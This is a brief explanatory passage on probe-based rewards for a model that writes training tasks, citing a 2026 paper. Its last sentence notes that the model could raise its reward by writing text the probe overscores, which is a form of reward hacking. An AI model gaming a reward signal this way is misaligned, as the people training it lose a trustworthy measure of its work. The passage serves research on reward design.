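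A critic can also be accurate but useless as a reward. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) used a probe on hidden states to reward a model for writing good training tasks. Some probes classified held-out tasks well but gave almost the same score to every task the model was currently writing, so the model had nothing to learn from. The probe read the hidden states of a frozen copy of the model, so training could not raise the reward by changing those states directly, but the model could still raise it by writing text that the probe scored too highly.
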